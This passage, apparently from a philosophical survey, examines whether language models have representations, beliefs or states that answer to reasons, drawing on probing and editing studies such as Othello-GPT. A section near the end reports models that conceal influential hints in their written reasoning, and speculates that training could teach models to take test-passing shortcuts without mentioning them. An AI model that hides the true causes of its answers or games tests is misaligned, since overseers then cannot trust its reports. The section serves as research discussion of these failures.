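The figures are for the layer where each probe did best on the trained network. The untrained baselines differ between the two papers, so comparisons within a row are safest.

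The labels matter if, for example, one number in the activation is +1 when a square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, so no fixed weight on that number can identify black discs. A nonlinear probe can identify them by combining the number with whose turn it is.

Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" carries the same information as labeling them by color, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But the legality of a move depends on which discs are the player's own, so "mine" and "yours" are, in Baker and colleagues' terms, a more usable format for that information.

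Late in the game, the probe is unlikely to be working out the board from a representation of the legal moves alone. With 10 squares empty, there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, but the 54 discs could have up to 2^54 arrangements of colors. Even if legal play can reach only a small fraction of these, a great many boards must share the same legal moves, so the probe could not identify the board from the moves alone.

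Probes have also found what look like maps and timelines in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and other models. Along some directions, the activation for an event fell between those for earlier and later events. An earlier study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a weaker match for colors. Names of similar colors, such as violet and purple, tended to produce similar activations in BERT and two related models.

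These results satisfy Information, but a probe can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. Even the untrained Othello network preserves some information about the moves, so Li and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on that network. The same control has caused problems for sparse autoencoders, a popular way to break activations into features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers, or another language model, then label each direction based on the inputs that activate it most.

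In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the method to networks with random weights. By standard automatic scores, the features were about as easy to label as those from trained networks. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even an untrained network gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond only to "horse" even though the network has learned nothing about horses.

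On a selection theory, these features have no content, because no history of training explains why they are there. A feature in a trained network might also be left over from before training, so being able to read it out does not show that training selected it. Features in untrained networks are a harder problem for a purely structural theory, which requires only that relations among activations mirror relations in the world. On that theory, an untrained network that preserves some relations in its input already represents them.

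Comparing networks with one another does not remove the difficulty. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models are more likely to appear similar by chance. When they controlled for this, much of the reported agreement between large models disappeared, although some agreement at a more local level remained.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its encoding of the board, Li and colleagues changed the encoding partway through the calculation. If square E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer because those layers could otherwise recover the original color from unedited activations.

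If the model used the board, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues compared those moves with an equal number of the model's top predictions, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards never appeared in training, so the model could not have memorized how to respond to them.

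Nanda and colleagues got much the same result by adding a single direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. This is strong evidence for Use, because the predictions changed to match the new board.

The model's internal board explains only part of how it predicts moves. From about halfway through the game, the model often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also learned shortcuts for endgames, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the model's predictions correctly in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so any shortcuts had not replaced the board.

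Interventions can also mislead if the researcher allows too much freedom in matching activations to a hypothesis. In a common method, the researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running and a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces the part of an activation that supposedly encodes a variable with the same part from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping is flexible enough. They also obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights, on a task those models could not perform.

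The mapping, rather than the network, can therefore perform most of the computation. This is less of a concern with Nanda and colleagues' edits, which use one fixed direction for each change to a square. Harding suggests treating a probe as a stand-in for how the rest of the network reads an activation only if it is linear and the smallest that succeeds. But these conditions rest on assumptions about how networks work that could be wrong, and a network could use information that no linear probe can read.

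This problem is more serious for some theories of representation than for others. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's relations (a homomorphism). If any mapping counts, almost any network has a world model of almost anything. A selection theorist can reject most of these mappings because they don't help explain why training kept the network's weights. A structural theorist needs another restriction, and usually requires that the system use the mapping.

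### When a correspondence counts

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. One is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. This rules out chance matches, such as one between the sizes of ten neurons and the order of ten towns along a road. The other is success relevance, which means that the system's success at its tasks depends on how well those relations match the relations in the world.

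An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that language models can meet the condition of causal sensitivity. When a model answered a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a vector that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". It often raised the capital's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. So later processing may depend on the relation between a country's vector and its capital's, but the mechanism is more complicated than this one addition.

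Yida Chen and colleagues came closer to testing success relevance. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then changed the activation for a city, such as Tokyo, so that the probes' reading moved closer to or farther from its real location. Moving the reading farther away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little. The researchers thought the models might already be using the available spatial information almost as well as they could.

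Williams has two reservations about this result. Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, but the models had only learned to predict text. An answer succeeds by the standard of that training if it is probable. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would become a false answer but remain a good prediction of what people write.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether patterns of word use would explain the results better than real geography. Nearby cities may often appear in similar sentences, so the activations could match real geography only because the text does. Williams proposes an experiment that would separate the two explanations. Nigeria's capital is Abuja, but people might mention Nigeria more often with Lagos. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the actual relations between countries and capitals,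 separately adjust them to fit the common word pairings, and compare how much each change improved the model's performance. They would measure performance by the probability of the text for a purely pre-trained model, and by the truth of its answers for a model with preference training.

Williams concludes that models trained only on text could represent the world through such correspondences, but that the evidence does not yet show they do. This seems right, though Othello-GPT does not require so strict a verdict, because in transcripts of legal games the moves and the board never disagree. Ordinary text sometimes disagrees with the world, and no experiment described here has changed a language model's match with the text independently of its match with the world.

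### Taxis and planets

Othello is also a favorable case because the model hardly ever makes a mistake. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far.

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes. They started with the real intersections and drew real streets wherever the routes allowed, adding other streets only when a route made no sense without them. The resulting map still contained streets with physically impossible orientations. To test whether occasional errors by a model with a good map could explain this, they reconstructed a second map from correct routes, with errors added at the same rate as the model's.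 That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model had not learned the street map of Manhattan.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) looks inside the network and reaches a different conclusion. It reports that the model accurately represents the intersections and the streets between them. Targeted interventions showed that the model uses this map to navigate. The strange routes could then come from the mechanisms that track the taxi's position on the map or choose the next turn.

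A person with a good map of Manhattan who is mistaken about which corner she is on will also take turns that make no sense. Someone reconstructing a map from her route would have to add streets that don't exist, even though her own map could be perfect. Vafa and colleagues' control did not test for this. They scattered errors through correct routes, but a traveler who loses her place can make a series of related errors. So the 2024 result shows that the model's routes were incoherent, but it is no longer good evidence that the model lacked a map.

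In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy to learn if the model had organized its predictions around Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², but the forces it produced were wrong. When the researchers looked for formulas that fit those forces, they found different formulas for different samples of data, and none was Newton's.

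The model may well represent where the planets are without representing the force that moves them, just as Johannes Kepler could describe their orbits decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Training rewarded the model for correct positions, so it would select a state that tracked force only if that helped predict positions more efficiently than the alternatives.

The further training tested what the model could easily learn next, which is not quite the same as what its activations already encoded. The reversal in the taxi case is a good reason to search the activations for force directly. But while losing track of its position could explain the taxi model's failures, this model located the planets too well for the same explanation to apply.

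### Is the network wrong, or the label?

The example of the traveler with a good map also bears on whether a theory should include Harding's Misrepresentation condition. Yetman leaves it out, holding that a state represents a feature if it carries exploitable information about the feature and plays a causal role in robust behavior related to it. Someone who always holds a good map upside down will fail reliably, and someone who stays on the highways will succeed with a map that is wrong about everything else. Yetman infers that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also call the condition redundant for their purposes.

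Yetman's examples show that someone can succeed with a false map and fail with a true one. They do not show that a map could represent a city without being able to be wrong about it. The highway example depends on the map being wrong about the smaller streets, so an account of what the map represents still has to explain how it can be wrong.

The disjunction problem becomes a practical difficulty when researchers label the parts of a network. If a feature they call "horse" fires for a cow in the dark, they can say that the network made a mistake, or they can change the label to "horse or cow at night". A feature that fires for several things may therefore seem to have several meanings when it really has one meaning and some errors.

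Harding's test does not quite settle the matter, because it finds errors only after somebody has chosen a task to judge them by. Suppose the task is to tell horses from cows. If researchers correct the activation so that probes read "not a horse", and the classifier then outputs "cow", its score improves, so the original firing was an error for that task. If the task were to find large animals, the same correction would improve nothing. Harding deliberately stipulates the task instead of looking for one that holds independently of interpreters.

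A natural proposal is to judge the feature's errors by what training optimized it to track, as well as looking at when it fires. Researchers could save copies of the network during training and silence the feature in each one. Suppose that silencing it made the network's answers worse for horses and better for cows at night. Firing for horses would then help explain why the feature survived training, while firing for cows would have survived even though it made the answers worse. That is a reason to keep the label "horse" and count firing for cows as an error.

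One objection to the proposal is that training rewards the output of the whole network, regardless of whether each part has a tidy meaning. A network could recognize every object correctly using a feature that fires for both horses and submarines, as long as other features distinguished the two. Silencing that feature would make the network worse at recognizing both. This result is consistent with the proposal, which implies that the feature means something like *horse or submarine*, so its firing for submarines is not an error. The proposal does not guarantee that every feature has a meaning people would find natural, but it still distinguishes a useful second meaning from a mistake that worsens the network's output.

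Looking at training helps less if the training images included no cows at night. Firing for them would never have helped or hurt, so they would not help explain the feature. A selection theorist could therefore leave them out of its content, just as pellets are no part of what fed the frog. But the same images would fit *horse-like outline* as well as *horse*, and if the content is the outline, firing for a cow that has it is not an error. Looking at training narrows the possible contents, but not always to one.

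Another proposal is that a feature's meaning depends on what the system goes on to predict when the feature fires. If the system confidently predicts a mane and no horns, and a flashlight then reveals horns, the system was wrong. If it gives a horse and a cow equal probability, the feature may simply mean *horse or cow*. This proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a record of training and it applies to distinctions that never mattered to anybody's survival, such as the one between a star and a comet. It also resembles inferentialism, because the content depends on what follows from the state.

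For a language model, researchers could activate the feature and see whether words such as "saddle" became more likely. But an image classifier that outputs a single label makes no later predictions to check. A theory also has to explain what makes a prediction of horns about horns. If the answer is that training compared such predictions with later inputs, the proposal depends on training after all. Later predictions seem more useful as evidence of what a feature means than as a full explanation of why it has that meaning.

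Researchers may not need to decide which firings were mistakes if they only want to predict how the network will respond to the next photograph of a cow in the dark. For that purpose, "horse or cow at night" is the better label because it predicts the firing. They do need to know which firings were mistakes if they want to repair the network or predict how more training on night-time photographs would change it.

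The same choice would arise for a tool that turned activations into whole sentences instead of one-word labels. Suppose the tool translates an activation as "a horse is standing in the field" when the picture shows a cow. The tool may have mistranslated the activation, or the activation itself may be wrong about the field. Researchers cannot tell which by comparing the sentence with the picture. They could edit the activation until the translation mentioned a cow, then check whether the model's later answers about horns and milk changed to match. If the answers did change, the translation probably describes something the model uses, and the original mistake was more likely the model's.

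## Do language models have states that answer to reasons?

A normative theory of content requires a different test of language models from probing or editing their activations. Editing an activation can show that a model uses a state. But for Brandom, a claim gets its content from what would count for or against it, and whoever makes the claim is responsible for defending it. Chatbots seem to give reasons and respond to them. If a user asks why a mushroom is poisonous, the chatbot gives an argument, and if the user objects, it replies.

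Three things a system might do are easily confused. It might produce text that states reasons, as a photocopier does when it copies a court judgment. It might have internal states that change as the reasons change, as a chess program does when it lowers its score for a move after finding a strong reply, even if it never prints an explanation. Or it might be answerable for a claim, like a witness whom the court can recall, confront with her earlier testimony and hold to any correction she makes. Language models clearly produce text that states reasons. Experiments can test whether their internal states change with the reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether any experiment could show that a model is answerable for what it writes.

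### How well Brandom's theory fits a transformer

Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's theory suits language models well. They begin with what Sellars called material inference. "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" is a good inference as it stands, and Sellars denied that it depends on an unstated premise about all apples. Programmers used to write rules of formal logic into AI systems, but a transformer learns the inference from "apple" to "fruit" without being given such rules, from the way people use the words. It also learns inferences that have exceptions, such as the one from having twenty dollars to being able to buy a twenty-dollar paperback, which fails if there is no bookshop nearby.

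Brandom also explains reference through links between expressions. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the word "it" picks up its reference from "that pig". In transformers, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one word draw on the vectors for other words. Arai and Tsugawa show that in one part of BERT, "it" is strongly linked to "that" and "pig". This is only one example, and it does not show that BERT uses the link to work out what "it" means. They also concede that Brandom's distinction between names and predicates fits transformers badly, because it depends on which substitutions preserve good inferences, and transformers do not sort words in this way.

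The more important part of Arai and Tsugawa's case concerns norms. They interpret a rater's bad mark in post-training as a sanction, a response that treats a move as wrong. They conclude that truth, for a chatbot, is a matter of consensus between the model and the people who interact with it. To show how little else constrains a model, they imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would then probably write that apples are rainbow-colored.

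This example counts against the fit with Brandom. His scorekeepers can look at an apple, and any one of them can reject what everyone else accepts. If truth were consensus, by contrast, nobody would be mistaken if the raters accepted the altered sentence. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a text-only model suits a version of inferentialism without perception, which is not Brandom's. They think models that also take in images might fit his theory better. They leave open whether a model can be a rational agent, which Brandom requires of anyone who uses concepts.

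### Conformity without commitment

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" (2026) argues that language models do not understand language at all. Its argument depends on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving as the rule requires. A planet's path conforms to the law of gravity, but the planet is not trying to obey the law and cannot get it wrong. According to the article, a model's answers show only this kind of conformity when they fit the pattern of good inference. Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends the argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*.

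The article supports this by comparing how children and models learn. When a child calls a cow a horse, an adult who corrects her treats her as having made a claim that she must defend or take back. Post-training also corrects a model, but according to the article, it only adjusts which words are likely to follow others. A chatbot may offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but on this view it is simulating assertion.

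Sambrotta also rejects two compromises. One is that a chatbot asserts things on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesman does. Sambrotta argues that in an ordinary chat, nobody in particular takes responsibility for the words. The other is that a chatbot is like a small child who has partly grasped the rules of inference. In Sambrotta's view, the model responds to a different kind of rule, about which words occur together. Sambrotta proposes calling a chatbot's statements "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no speaker who can take on the commitment.

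The spokesman comparison works in some cases. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer can reasonably hold the shop to it. But the commitment belongs to the shop, so the promise is not evidence about the model's internal states.

The comparison with children is less convincing than it looks. Corrections change the later behavior of both children and models. On Brandom's theory, the child is different because other people treat her as committed to what she says. But people can treat a chatbot that way too, so the argument needs a reason why they would be wrong to do so. Sambrotta (2023) argues in *If God Looked Into AIs* that we can hold someone responsible only if we can judge their actions right or wrong and they can learn from sanctions, and that machines cannot appreciate anything *as* a punishment or reward. But the same article denies that understanding language requires any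 special subjective experience, so it is unclear why a sanction has to feel bad, as long as it changes what the system does.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a better reason, which is that a model does not understand a reward as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. A child who is told that the animal is a cow can ask why, and the child's original answer may even have been right, whereas an update to a model's weights gives the model nothing to dispute. This is convincing about training but less so about conversation, where a correction is a sentence and the model can reply that the animal has no horns. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that even in conversation, models only generate candidate moves, and people determine whether those moves have any standing.

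Leighton (2026) thinks in *Do LLMs Speak?* that these disputes conflate questions about meaning with questions about agency. A chatbot's sentence could have a definite role in inference because of how English speakers use the words, even if the chatbot is not an agent that can commit itself to anything. That role would give the sentence content, but it would not give content to any activation inside the model.

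### Does a model take back what it said?

Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can refer to the right things and still write false or unstable statements about them. Brandom's theory suggests a way to test for this instability. A speaker who learns that a premise is false is no longer entitled to a conclusion that depended on it, and should withdraw the conclusion or find other support.

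Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025, using three prompts:

1. The first asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban and favored regulation, partly because AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".
2. The second asked it to reconsider in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but still opposed a ban, on the ground that we regulate social media rather than banning it.
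3. The third stated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with the claim about comfort. The model answered that it would, and that a ban would become "more defensible" if the companions worked like addictive substances.

Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view but did not fully revise its own. It never wrote that the claim about comfort was false, and it mostly treated the studies as hypothetical.

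This verdict seems harsh. Muhammad had made up the finding for the test, so a conditional answer was arguably accurate. The claim about comfort could also still be true, since whisky, for example, gives some lonely people real comfort but leaves them worse off. The finding undermines the step from comfort to overall benefit, and the model did weaken its opposition to a ban.

Muhammad admits that the test is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way, but replies that other people can hold a person to what she said and treat her revision as binding, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. If that is the reason, the transcript adds little to the argument, because the model would have been just as unbound after a perfect retraction. The reply is also only partly true. Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, because they are part of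 the text it is continuing. A new conversation normally begins without them, unless the product keeps a record.

A more informative test would introduce a premise, check whether the model's answers about its consequences change, and then withdraw it. Researchers could tell a model, or train it to state, that the only bridge in an invented town has closed. A model that has merely learned the sentence may repeat that the bridge is closed and still send an ambulance across it. If the model has also updated the consequences, it should predict a slower ambulance and a busier ferry, but its answers about unrelated facts, such as the height of the church tower, should stay the same. When the researchers then say that the report was a mistake, the model should return to its earlier answers about the ambulance and the ferry. They could also read and edit activations at each stage to check whether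 an internal state changed and whether it produced the new answers. Success would be good evidence of states that change as the reasons change, even if nobody could hold the model to its answers.

### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons inside the network instead of in its text. They build on the idea that reasons behave like forces. A reason pushes toward some propositions and away from others, and reasons can add up or cancel each other out.

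To apply the method to an image classifier, a researcher collects a set of labeled images and records a neuron's activation for each one. This list of numbers is the neuron's "reasons vector". The researcher starts by giving every image the same probability, multiplies each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation for that image, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A proposition such as *this is a horse* corresponds to the set of images for which it is true. The strength with which the neuron supports it is

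strength = ½ log(odds of the proposition afterward / odds beforehand)

A negative strength means that the neuron counts against the proposition.

The horse detector from the disjunction problem, for example, fired for 95 of 100 horses, 30 of 40 cows at night and none of the other 860 images. If its activation is 2 when it fires and 0 when it does not, each of the 125 images that made it fire gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, and every other image gets a weight of 1. The horses' weights add up to 95 × 7.39 + 5 ≈ 707, and the other images' weights add up to 30 × 7.39 + 870 ≈ 1,092. The odds of a horse therefore rise from 100/900 to 707/1,092, a factor of about 5.8, so the strength is ½ log 5.8 ≈ 0.88.

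| Proposition | Odds beforehand | Odds afterward | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| One of the 125 images that made the unit fire | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Neither a horse nor a cow at night | 6.14 | 0.92 | −0.95 |

One reason can support many of these propositions, so the method does not require choosing among them. But the strengths put the first three in the same order as mutual information did and give no basis for counting the firings for cows as errors, so the method does not solve the disjunction problem.

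Hornischer and Leitgeb applied the method to LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one of their examples, a neuron supports with strength 2.36 the proposition that the image shows a 3. This multiplies the odds of a 3 by e^4.72, or about 112. If one image in ten shows a 3, the probability rises from 10% to about 93%.

They then changed the activations of 20 neurons, chosen by their strengths, in one of LeNet's later layers. For nine of the ten digits, changing the neurons that counted most against the correct answer made the network stop giving that answer every time. Making it switch to a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing 10 of the 896 numbers in the last layer's activation turned 97.9% of its correct "positive" classifications into "negative"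 ones. The edits were large and could have disrupted the networks in other ways, so getting LeNet to give a chosen digit is the more persuasive result.

These experiments suggest that the networks use the neurons' activations to reach their conclusions. But "reason" here means evidence, in the way that black clouds are a reason to expect rain, even though clouds do not respond to reasons themselves. A state that answered to reasons would also have to lose its influence when something undercut it. For example, a neuron's activation might be evidence that a review is positive when the text says "a triumph from start to finish". If the text then says that the critic was being sarcastic, the activation should fall, or something later in the network should cancel its effect. Researchers could test for this with the same method.

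### When the written reasons are not the cause

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The justification this text gives for an answer can differ from what caused the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied this in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by giving them questions with misleading hints, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. It examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer and searched the text for keywords that referred to the hint.

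| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The hint was therefore missing from the final answer in about two-thirds of cases and from the reasoning in about 12%. The keyword search probably overstates how often models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning, because it would count a sentence that mentions the hint only to dismiss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the rate of omission varied widely among model families, and that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. It also found that the exact rates depended on the method used to classify the text, but the ranking of the models did not.

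If a model picks B because of a hint and then gives a valid proof of B that doesn't mention the hint, the proof justifies the answer but doesn't explain why the model chose it. "I chose B because of the hint" could be an honest explanation but a poor justification. An evaluator can check the proof to decide whether to accept B, but needs to know about the hint to predict what the model will answer next time.

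The written reasoning can still affect the answer when it omits the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint may work through the reasoning, for example by changing how it frames the question at the start or how it weighs the evidence near the end. Researchers can investigate this by cutting the reasoning off at different sentences, having the model continue many times from each point, and seeing where the answers begin to shift. If the hint led the model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument led it to answer B, then the hint and the argument both helped cause the answer.

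Training could widen the gap between the reasons a model writes and the real causes of its behavior. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, so its reasoning could come to look better while revealing less about what the model does.

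### Could training make a state answerable to reasons?

Rewarding a model for persuasive explanations has the same weakness as penalizing its written reasoning, because both act on what the model writes, regardless of how it reached its answer. Developers could instead ask each question in several versions, some with a relevant premise removed and others with an irrelevant hint added. They would reward the model when its answer changed without the premise and stayed the same despite the hint.

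Hornischer and Leitgeb tried a simpler way of training for better reasons. They added a term to LeNet's loss that fell as each digit's output neuron more strongly supported the proposition that the image showed that digit. The network's accuracy stayed at about 99.1%, and it correctly classified 78.6% of images altered to fool it, compared with 69.9% for an otherwise identical network trained without the term. With stronger alterations, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%. Using a different measure of good reasons did not produce this improvement. The experiment shows that training can strengthen the evidence that a network's states provide for its conclusions, but it did not test whether those states respond to objections.

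If training with varied premises worked, a teleosemanticist could say that some of the model's states had acquired the function of tracking how well the evidence supports a claim. To check this, researchers could disable such a state at several stages of training and see whether the model's answers stopped following the premises. They could also edit the state and see whether the model became more or less likely to draw the conclusion. If both tests succeeded, a state that registered strong support where there was none would be a misrepresentation, even if the model never had to defend its conclusion to anybody.

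An inferentialist could reply that the model had only learned to make finer discriminations, as a parrot might. Tinto's *Beyond Observable Performance* (2026) uses Kripke's discussion of rules to argue that meeting external criteria is not enough for linguistic competence, because meaning depends on public normative practices. Sambrotta likewise holds that sophisticated behavior alone cannot show that a system takes part in giving reasons, but allows that future systems may come closer to doing so.

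A stronger candidate would be a system that kept a lasting record of its claims. If it called an animal a horse and then learned that the animal had horns, it would withdraw the claim, avoid repeating it to other users the following week, and warn anyone who had relied on it. It would also keep track of other people's commitments and contest corrections when it had grounds to. Inferentialists could not dismiss such a system just because it ran on statistical regularities, since Brandom accepts that people's capacities conform to regularities too. They would have to explain why people should not hold the system responsible for its claims. Probing or editing its activations could not settle that question, because it concerns how people ought to treat the system.

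## Does representing the world give a system beliefs or a mind?

A thermostat turns on the heating because of an internal state that varies with the temperature of the room. On a teleosemantic theory, that state probably represents the temperature, and misrepresents it if the sensor sticks. Few people would say that the thermostat believes the room is cold, let alone that it understands heat or has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that some states of language models have content, but not that the models understand anything, have minds or are conscious.

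On this view, content is not enough for understanding. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues for a different claim, that a system can understand something without having states directed at the world.

A model could understand bridges even if its states track only what engineers believe about them. If it can work out from those beliefs why a certain bridge would collapse and what would hold it up, it seems natural to say that it understands bridges. The model will repeat any mistake that all engineers share, but engineers who share a mistake still understand a great deal about bridges. Its understanding is more fragile than an engineer's, because an engineer would notice when the bridge fell, while the model could learn of it only after somebody wrote about it. That does not show that the model has no understanding. Its states do have content, though the content concerns people's beliefs.

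### Four standards for a belief

A belief is a more specific thing than a representation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief fail. A person who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but a language model cannot collect the dollar. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

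- accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer
- coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on a sentence, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences
- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject
- use: the model relies on it, as one would on a belief, in producing its output

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using examples such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes were accurate, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they tried the probes on sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes therefore met the standard of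 accuracy on the original sentences but failed on coherence. They may have been detecting another property that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

Collin Burns and colleagues had started from coherence instead. They looked for a state that assigns consistent probabilities to a sentence and its negation. Researchers can check this consistency without knowing which of the two is true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, though nobody knows which. This method also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because too many things are coherent. What most Westerners believe is fairly consistent, for instance, so a probe could pass the test by detecting common opinion.

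Researchers can test whether a system uses a supposed belief by changing it. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, the model is using that state as a belief. This is generally harder to test than whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, because a belief's effect depends on what the system is trying to do, and true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

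Two of the standards seem to describe beliefs that are convenient for researchers rather than beliefs in general. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true sentences from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. That counts against uniformity, but a model that stored truth in several ways might have beliefs just as much as one that stored it in a single way. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity because it makes the state useful to researchers.

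They also choose accuracy over reasonableness partly because accuracy is easier to test. But a model trained on forged encyclopedias could have mostly false beliefs that its evidence supports well. Accuracy therefore cannot be part of what makes a state a belief, though it is a sensible place to start looking for beliefs in models trained on ordinary text.

### From Paris to the claim that Paris is in France

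A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Paris may represent Paris. But it does not by itself represent the proposition that Paris is in France, which can be true or false. The features for "Paris" and "France" could both be active when a model reads that Paris is in France, that it is not, or that someone wonders whether it is.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to find the propositions a system represents, not just the concepts. From a list of active concepts that included *kill* and *humans*, they could not tell whether the system was representing an order to kill people or a ban on it. He argues that they also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. His long-term aim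 is "thought logging", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on one or both of two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, so a unit that fires in response to cats represents cats. On the use principle, a state represents what it directs later processing and behavior toward, so a unit represents cats if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. These principles match the first two of Harding's three conditions. Chalmers treats the third, the possibility of misrepresentation, as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as part of what determines a state's content. The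 information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle works better for those concepts, but often doesn't settle which of several possible contents a state has.

The information principle is not enough to identify a system's goals. A system usually has a goal before achieving it, so the state that represents the goal will not correlate with the goal being achieved. Researchers also have to look at what the system does. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if the system's beliefs were true. This may be why, as Chalmers notes, probing works for states like beliefs but does not easily extend to goals.

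Existing methods provide only partial evidence that a model has beliefs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed something like a belief. But when later researchers gave it the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state did well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use but badly on their standard of coherence.

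Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading propositions in 2024. A list of active concepts would be the same whether a text said that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France or the reverse. The researchers therefore used one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name went with which country. This method works for kinds of facts the researchers chose in advance, but a thought log would also have to include facts they had not expected.

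A successful thought log would not by itself show that the system had a mind. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as representing that the room is at 60 degrees and aiming for 70. These attitudes could help people predict what an AI system will do, whether or not they count as mental.

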